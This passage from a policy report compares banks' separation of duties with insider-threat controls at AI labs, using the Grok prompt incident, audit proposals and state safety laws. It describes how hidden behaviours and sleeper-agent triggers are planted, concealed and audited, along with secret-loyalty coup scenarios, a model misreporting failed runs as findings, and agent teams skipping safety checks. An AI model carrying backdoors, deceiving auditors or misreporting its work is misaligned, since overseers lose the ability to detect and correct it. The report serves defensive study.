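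The FMSB also suggests that banks might simulate unauthorised trades to test their controls. This would provide some of the information missing from the public cases. A bank that planted 100 false trades of various kinds would know how many its staff caught, how long they took, and how many they stopped investigating after asking only the trader.

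## The corresponding duties and roles in an AI lab

An AI lab can apply the FMSB's test of what each employee is able to do. It has to ask who can change a model, who records the change, who tests the result, who approves a release, who allocates computing power and who holds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

The table pairs each bank duty with its closest counterpart in an AI lab. The pairings are this report's own analogy, not an industry standard, so the last column shows how far published work supports each one.

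| Duty in a bank | Closest duty in an AI lab | Support in published work |
|---|---|---|
| Executing a trade | Changing training data, weights or a deployed system's instructions | Good: researchers and state laws treat unauthorised changes by insiders as a risk |
| Booking the trade | Keeping experiment records and logs | Partial: most proposals concern logs of how staff use models |
| Confirming it with the other party | Evaluation by people who do not report to the developers | Good for independent evaluation, though its purpose is usually to find dangerous abilities |
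| Custody and settlement | Storing weights and approving release | Good: labs restrict access to weights, and researchers want audits of release decisions |
| Funding the margin | Allocating computing power | Thin: an audit proposal includes it among the records to inspect |
| Internal and outside audit | Internal and outside audit | Strong: detailed proposals and one state law |

### From a change to an independent test

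A lab employee who changes how a model behaves can commit the lab, much as a trader commits a bank. The employee might alter the weights or the data for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. If the system is already in use, editing the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message may be enough. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) count insiders who "maliciously modify" models as a threat, alongside those who steal or misuse them. They warn that such tampering could compound, since labs use existing models to help build new ones.

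In an AI lab, the experiment record corresponds to the trade booking. It lists the data, code and settings behind each version of a model. The developer who changes the model usually writes the first entry, as a trader does, so the lab needs a second record to check it against. The training computers can supply one by logging which files they read. Someone other than the developer must then compare the two records.

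Records are of little use if nobody reads them. According to the Office of Representative Casar's *Anthropic follow up letter*, the first of several incidents during Anthropic's own evaluations of its models happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Labs also change models by accident. Delaney and colleagues note at least two incidents in which Anthropic mistakenly trained against its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that monitors can read for signs of trouble. Anthropic was uncertain how much this had affected the reasoning of one finished model, Mythos Preview. A deliberate change could presumably also leave a lab unsure what it has made.

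Developers' own test results are a bit like a trader's word that the other bank has agreed to a trade. For something closer to a real confirmation, the lab needs evaluators who do not report to the developers and who test the exact version the lab will use. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that labs already commission outside tests. METR and Apollo Research look for dangerous abilities and deception, and Irregular looks for hacking skills. These tests were not designed to catch a rogue employee, so a model that someone had altered in some other way could pass them all.

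### Weights, releases and computing power

Model weights are a lab's closest equivalent to the bonds that Iguchi sold from Daiwa's custody department, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, lists more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

Releasing a model resembles settling a trade because the lab delivers the model to other people. Requiring approval can hold back a release. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), tests of Mythos 5 showed a large increase in hacking ability, and Anthropic kept the model from general release until it had broader safeguards ready.

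But a bank settles every trade, while a lab can use a model without ever releasing it, so a check that comes only at release would miss any model the lab keeps internal. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no current plans to release a stronger model. Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment of that model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

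*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that labs control internal use separately. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise decisions about it. Each employee's level of access would depend on what their work requires.

Computing power is the closest counterpart to margin, because a large training run needs a lot of it and researchers usually have to get it from somebody else. If a cluster logs 50,000 chip-hours in a week and approved experiments account for 46,000, someone outside the research team could ask what used the other 4,000. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say auditors should be able to see how a lab allocates computing power, but that is a much weaker check than a clearer's daily demand for payment. Checking chip-hours would also miss a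 small change to post-training data, which may need no extra computing power.

### The altered instructions at xAI

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about baseball, video games or a streaming service. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement, in which xAI admitted that the existing review process for such changes "was circumvented".

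xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the employee or explain how the change got past the reviewers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review had a technical gap or whether somebody had the authority to skip it.

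The company had already had one warning in February, when *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Grok had been blocking results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Newsday, co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone at the company for confirmation.

The employee in May did the equivalent of making an unauthorised trade, and the missing safeguard was an approval that nobody could bypass. Concealment played little part, because Grok gave its altered answers in public and users noticed within a day. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that caused the response to come up far more often than intended. A more careful change might have lasted much longer.

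Publishing Grok's instructions lets outsiders check them, but only if the published copy is the one Grok is running. The instructions are also only one of the ways to change the chatbot's behaviour. On 7 July 2025 xAI updated a different part of Grok's code, and the chatbot began posting Nazi references, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed a bad update, not a rogue employee, but the incident still suggests that a lab has to review every way a chatbot's behaviour can be changed, much as Macquarie needed a check on the trades that its evening comparison left out. Later that month, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which of the checks promised in May it had put in place.

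### Two invented engineers

Suppose a lab is preparing an assistant that gives shopping advice, and an engineer named Ruth wants it to favour one company's products. She can alter the post-training data, edit the tests and approve the release, and no colleague has to review her work. She can therefore add examples that praise the company, change any test that would reveal the bias and sign the release herself, without having to deceive a colleague.

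Ruth is in the position Leeson was in at Barings. In 1994, Barings's auditors recommended giving his extra duties to other people, and the same remedy applies to her. Somebody should then check that she has lost the access, because nobody checked this with Leeson.

Daniel works at a lab that has already divided the duties this way. He can change the post-training data, but he cannot edit the tests or approve a release. But he used to run the tests, so he knows roughly what they cover, when they happen and which odd results the testers tend to dismiss.

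Daniel's position is closer to Kerviel's. The lab cannot solve the problem by taking away another power, because his job requires the one he has left. Banning testers from moving into development would be a serious loss, since most of them are presumably honest and know useful things about how models fail. The lab can cancel his old access and change some of the tests after he moves. More importantly, testers who find something odd should not accept Daniel's explanation without checking it. They can look at the data the training run used, or ask someone outside his team to explain the result.

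| Check | Effect on Ruth | Effect on Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Other people edit the tests and approve releases | Takes away her means of hiding the change | None, because his lab already does this |
| A second person approves each change to the data | Helps if that person reads the change and does not work for her | Helps on the same conditions |
| Testers add cases that developers have not seen | Little, while she can edit the tests | Makes his old knowledge less useful |
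| Someone compares the approved data with the data the training run used | Exposes changes made after approval, if she controls neither record | The same |
| Testers settle odd results from the records and not from the developer | Little, while she approves the release | Closes the gap that Kerviel used |

Approving each change to the data is the only check in the table that can stop the bias before training starts. But a reviewer who receives 100,000 new examples will probably read a few and sign off, so the lab still needs the later checks.

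### What labs disclose about insiders

Much of the public detail on how labs protect themselves against their own staff comes from Anthropic. Its rule on access to weights is part of a tier of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's report on the tier also lists procedures for managing changes to its systems and limits on how fast data can leave its network. Weights are very large files, so these limits make them slow to steal and give the company time to notice. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report added sections on automatic monitoring of how staff use its coding tool and on monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The controls on changes and pull requests come closest to addressing the problem that Ruth and Daniel pose, since most of the others guard against theft or misuse.

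The company's 2025 policy, which *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes, promised robust controls against "basic insider risk" but put sophisticated insiders out of scope. It defined a basic insider as someone with no access, even temporary, to systems that process weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who had such access or could request it.

So the distinction depended on access and had little to do with skill. Ruth would probably count as a sophisticated insider even if her methods were crude, and so would many people who train models as their ordinary work. Separation of duties is mainly meant to control these employees. In February 2026 Anthropic still placed them out of scope for ASL-3. Delaney and colleagues quote its explanation that defending against them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

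Anthropic adopted a new policy that same month. According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy calls for protection against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives. It also names Security Level 4, the second-highest of five levels in a scheme from the research organisation RAND. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now recommends this level for the industry and no longer commits to it alone, though the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

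The monitoring has gaps too. rud.is notes that, as of August 2026, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip rather than its own monitoring.

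Other labs' public statements are more general. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". Google DeepMind's framework describes protections for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, which concerns the model more than the staff. An outsider could not tell from either passage whether one employee can change a model, test it and approve its release.

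### Proposals for internal-use reports

Delaney and colleagues want labs to report regularly to regulators on the risks of using their own models, including the risk from insiders. On insiders, a lab would describe what its models could help a malicious employee do, how it vets staff, and what opportunities its controls leave open. The last part is the most relevant to separation of duties. It would include:

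- how many people can use each internal model, train it further or reach its weights
- how many can use versions with reduced safety filters
- whether the lab logs every interaction
- which sensitive operations need more than one person's authorisation
- the results of security tests that simulate an attack by an insider

The material on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published account of the controls could help someone get around them. If a change seriously undermined its earlier case that a model was safe to use, the lab would have 14 days to submit a full update.

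A regulator would learn far more from this list than from what labs now publish. But the list counts people at each level of access separately, so a lab could answer every item without disclosing how many people can both change a model and edit its tests, which a regulator would also need to know.

### Proposals for audit

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels of a lab that such a team could audit. Audits of the model would test its behaviour and abilities. Audits of the surrounding systems would cover access controls, logging, monitoring and the protection of weights. Audits of governance would examine release decisions, how staff escalate problems, and who can override a control.

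A governance audit would be the quickest way to find Ruth, because the rules on who may do what should show her three powers. Daniel's powers would look proper on paper, so to find the weakness he could exploit, auditors would have to take some odd test results from the past year and check what evidence the testers had used to close them.

Gomez and colleagues point out that findings about models go out of date fastest, while governance changes more slowly. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit of models would miss most releases. They suggest auditing different levels on different schedules and having an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. This auditor could see the most sensitive material without sharing all of it. But the auditor may find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company that its founders still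 run.

They found little evidence that outside assurance yet covers labs' organisational controls. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI may push labs towards such assurance. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for providing assurance about their risk management to the board or an equivalent body. Delaney and colleagues add that signatories must protect against insider threats.

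Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The first level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Auditors would get access to training processes and governance records and could interview staff.

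At the lower levels, a lab could mislead its auditors as Barings misled Deloitte, by passing on a rogue employee's false entries in good faith. Interviews with staff might help, because Leeson's floor traders reportedly knew that much of his profit was invented.

Some outside review already happens. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had no complaint about how the company presented its evidence, but recommended better surveys of how staff use its models, with a larger sample. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes procedures for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Reviewing a report is a useful check on the company's reasoning, but it is a much smaller job than testing who can change what.

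### Laws in Illinois, California and New York

Illinois is the third US state to pass a broad safety law for the most advanced AI models, after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill, SB 315, passed the state's Senate 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

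Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three laws use similar thresholds. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and New York's applies only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

The reporting periods in the table come from Delaney and colleagues for California, the text of the bill for Illinois, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for New York.

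| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports on risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | The same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

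The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer, from 1 January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever material the job reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report must contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

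The audit could cover Ruth's three powers, but the law does not guarantee that it will. Each developer writes its own safety framework, which must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law does not require different people to change, test and release a model, so an auditor might report that a developer had followed its framework even though the framework let one person do all three. A critical auditor could raise the problem when assessing internal controls, so the result will depend largely on how auditors interpret the requirement to assess them.

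The duty to report incidents is narrower. In Illinois, an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The bias that Ruth introduced would not qualify on that ground, nor would a change like the one to Grok, which altered its instructions rather than its weights. Under a similar rule for banks, Société Générale would not have had to report Kerviel's first hidden trades to its regulator.

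Employees may notice such a change before an auditor does. The Illinois law requires large developers to give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers or breaches of the law. The company must update the person who reports every month and show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not show it to that person. An employee who thinks a colleague has altered a model can therefore report it to someone other than that colleague or their shared manager, provided the danger is catastrophic enough for the law to cover.

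## Where an AI lab differs from a bank

Leeson's and Kerviel's positions were hard to hide partly because of how banks work. Exchanges demanded real money, false trades had dates when somebody would ask about them, other people kept some of the records, and both men had superiors who could have stopped them. An AI lab cannot count on any of these conditions, though it can replace some of them.

### No outside party sends a bill

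When Leeson's futures lost money, Barings had to pay margin to SIMEX, the Singapore futures exchange. If an engineer trains a model to favour one company's products, the lab doesn't have to pay anyone. Users get worse advice, but most of them will never know, and the lab's accounts don't change.

A lab can meter its computing power instead, but the meter reveals less when the change needs little training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. For half of the copies, it used only 6,000 example conversations, including 3,000 ordinary ones that kept the model behaving normally the rest of the time.

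By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Assuming the conversations averaged 2,000 tokens, planting a behaviour took about 5 × 10^18 operations. This is one twenty-millionth of the 10^26 operations at which the American state laws begin to apply. One chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about three and a half hours, which a lab with thousands of unexplained chip-hours a week would not notice.

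Metering is more useful against someone who wants to do a lot of work in secret, such as training a whole new model or running thousands of copies of an existing one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. It recommends that labs disclose who is using their AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. A lab that rents its chips also gets a bill from the cloud company, and the lab's staff cannot edit that bill. But the lab would learn little from a single total, as Société Générale found with its margin payments. A lab that owns its data centres has only its own meters.

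A lab can also create an outside record of the model. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and saving it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. If an outside auditor keeps a copy, an engineer who later alters the model cannot make the altered version match the auditor's record. The fingerprint would not expose a behaviour that the engineer planted during training, because the weights would already contain it when the fingerprint was taken.

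### A planted behaviour has no due date

Kerviel had to keep replacing his false trades before anyone asked about them, but a behaviour planted in a model needs no upkeep. It can have no effect until a trigger appears, such as a date, a phrase or a type of user. Forethought points out that researchers have already built demonstration models of this kind, known as "sleeper agents".

Routine testing is unlikely to catch a behaviour that has a rare trigger. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in a million, a lab that tests the model on 100,000 typical conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the trigger is a secret password, testing more typical conversations will hardly help.

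A lab can instead have investigators look for hidden behaviour. Marks and colleagues tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training, even by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

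The unsuccessful team was in much the same position as a clerk who could only ask Kerviel. One team is too few to prove that access made the difference, but a later experiment by Taylor and colleagues also suggests that it did. Sheshadri and colleagues report that questioning the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Human teams cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

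Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses. When it could use only ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI model to write many passages of plain text, outside the usual conversation format, for the tested model to continue.

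The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The agent did worst on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against disclosure. It succeeded in an average of 22.2% of runs on these models, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Another planted behaviour had a trigger that made it hard to find. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, presumably because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. One tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

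These success rates may overstate how well a real audit would do, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. They may also understate it, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and had no tool for reading the training data.

An auditor also has to avoid flagging harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the auditing methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent caught three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so these models were much easier to catch than a rogue employee would be.

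A lab can partly make up for the missing due date by setting its own. It has the weights of its old models, so it can test them again when a better method appears, or before it uses a model for something more dangerous. Its auditors can also start from the training records. Forethought wants them to see the training data, the code that produced it and the detailed history of changes to that code. Three thousand conversations praising one company's products should be easier to find in those records than their effect is to detect in the model's answers, provided the records are complete and somebody reads them.

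### The same model on both sides of a check

A bank's trader and its settlements clerk are different people, even when one has too much influence over the other. But a lab may have one copy of an AI model write its code and another copy review it. Both copies have any flaw or planted behaviour in the model, so the reviewer may miss the very mistakes the author made.

Copies can also be poor checkers when nobody has tampered with them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine that all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.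 Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which already comes to $1,080 per patient across all 100.

The teams' programs were less safe than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, they caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models.

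In each team, a manager agent had divided the job into eight parts, one for each coder. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often than agents working alone. They were also less likely to notice that it would miss sick patients, and less likely to try to fix this when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

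The table gives their estimates for the sepsis task across the five models. The last column compares runs that matched on whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Extra cases caught when testing, noticing and fixing were alike |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
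| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 12 points |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column, which suggests that the teams did worse mainly because they checked and fixed less. The safety document seems instead to have made each coder more cautious.

Having the agents review one another's code did not reliably help. It made little difference whether the reviewers were separate agents, fellow coders or the manager, or whether they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety document with a lead who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file in it.

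This remedy would seem odd to a bank, because it gives one party power over both the work and the check, as Barings gave Leeson. It helped here because the agents were neglecting a problem and had no reason to hide one. Unlike the human pairs in the die-rolling experiment, they had no reward to share. But a safety lead with a planted behaviour would be very well placed to protect it. A lab worried about deception as well as neglect could let the lead test everything and block a release, while others make the changes.

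The evidence is less clear outside the sepsis task. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which neglected checks consistently explained part of the gap. All the teams ran on Claude models, and the researchers used another Claude model to judge from the transcripts which agents had tested the program or ignored a problem.

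AI models may also be too generous to their own work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its staff's regular work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater ability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

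*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra might have accepted that finding too.

AI can be very good at checking people's work, though. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of academic articles were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Replacing all AI checkers with people could therefore make the checks worse.

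A lab can instead use a checker that differs from the author. In *AuditBench*, a Claude model investigated models built on Meta's Llama. This gives only partial independence, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share some blind spots. An ordinary program can do some checks without AI judgement, such as comparing the data approved for a training run with the data actually used.

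### When the person with the secret runs the lab

Leeson and Kerviel hid their results from people who had the authority to stop them, but a chief executive who secretly changed a model would have authority over the engineers, testers and security staff. Allfirst's three offices gave limited protection when all three reported to one treasurer. Separate teams in a lab have the same weakness if they all answer to the person they need to check.

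Forethought considers leaders within AI projects the greatest risk for what it calls secret loyalties. A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve an institution while advancing one person's interests. The argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always required the help of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and that any of them can refuse. AI systems that surpass human experts could replace these people. An executive who wanted to use such systems this way would also have unusual opportunities to do so:

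- Executives can influence who gets computing power, and can demand unmonitored access to the strongest models by saying it will make them more productive.
- Once AI systems do most of the development, an executive could have them insert a secret loyalty without any other person knowing.
- Those systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation, and eventually to systems that a government or an army uses.
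- Outside auditors might have weaker AI than the lab and too little access to its models and data to discover the loyalty.

The argument rests on opportunity and incentive, and Forethought illustrates it with invented scenarios. It assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared. Forethought believed it would be very difficult at that time to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. The danger would grow as a lab replaced its engineers with AI, because fewer people would be there to notice.

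Stix and colleagues have a related concern, that a lab using its most capable AI only internally could gain power without outsiders noticing. They reviewed more than 20 laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. Regulators might therefore be able to examine some of this use under existing rules, although a lab could dispute that reading.

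Forethought recommends separation of duties, with different human teams controlling different stages of development, even after AI could do all of it, and several people reviewing all the code. Security should hold against the most senior executives as well as junior staff. A dedicated team should also try to insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions to find out whether anyone would catch it.

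The most serious objection is that a leader who can order these safeguards can also remove them. Forethought accepts that this could happen but thinks some would survive. A lab cannot on its own change the terms of a government contract, and abolishing an independent board or ending public disclosures would alert people who stand to lose from the change. Forethought also expects that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so removing easy opportunities might prevent most attempts. The traders' histories offer some support for this, since both began with small positions and took much larger ones after nobody had stopped them.

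Another difficulty is that a chief executive may not need secrecy. He could openly have the lab train its models to give his instructions priority, and every record would then correctly show an approved decision. Separation of duties is designed to expose unauthorized actions, and here there would be none. Forethought proposes that labs share their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave, so that outsiders can object to such a rule. This works only if the outsiders have some power over the lab, for example as customers or regulators.

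Engineers often retrain models as part of ordinary research, and requiring a second team's approval each time would slow them down. Forethought concedes that many of its security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risk. It wants research into less burdensome ones, partly because a leader would find it harder to justify removing them. It also wants trusted outsiders to have access to powerful models, so that no small group has them to itself. Wider access would make it harder for an executive to gain a secret advantage, but it could also let more people misuse the models. For military abilities, Forethought recommends oversight by several government bodies instead of wide access.

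Separation of duties at a lab therefore sometimes requires the second person to work outside the lab. An outside auditor who has a fingerprint of the model's weights, or a government customer that has the right to inspect the training records, can keep checking after the chief executive has told everyone inside the lab to stop checking.

### Complete records and repeatable runs

Société Générale's inspectors had to piece together Kerviel's methods from trade entries and old emails. A lab can keep much better evidence because nearly all the work on a model happens on computers. It can save each version of the data, code and weights, and send the logs to a store that developers cannot edit. The lab has to set this up before anything goes wrong, and someone other than the developers has to control the store.

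A lab can also rerun the training it is investigating. Suppose it suspects that Daniel, the engineer in the earlier example, has biased its shopping assistant. It can retrain the model from its state before post-training, using the approved data, and see whether the bias returns. If the bias does not return, Daniel may have used something that nobody approved. If it does, the cause is probably in the approved data or code, and the lab can retrain without parts of the data until the bias disappears.

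The two versions will rarely have identical weights, because small rounding differences build up when many chips share the work, so the lab would have to compare how the versions behave over many conversations. A lab can afford to repeat a short stage of post-training, but repeating the entire training of a leading model would usually cost too much to justify on a suspicion.

Repetition also lets a lab measure how good its checks are. The FMSB suggested that banks test theirs by simulating unauthorised trades, and *AuditBench* is a large exercise of the same kind. It covers 56 models and 13 sets of tools, with 16 attempts at each combination, for a total of 11,648 investigations in which the researchers knew the right answer. A lab could plant behaviours in copies of its own models that it never releases, and count how many its auditors miss.

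Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by short, narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. This matters less for a rogue employee, whose change would probably also be narrow and deliberate. But an employee who knows the lab's tests, as Daniel does, could choose the training method that is hardest to audit. For him, the 22.2% audit success rate on the hardest models is a better guide than the best tool's overall 58%.
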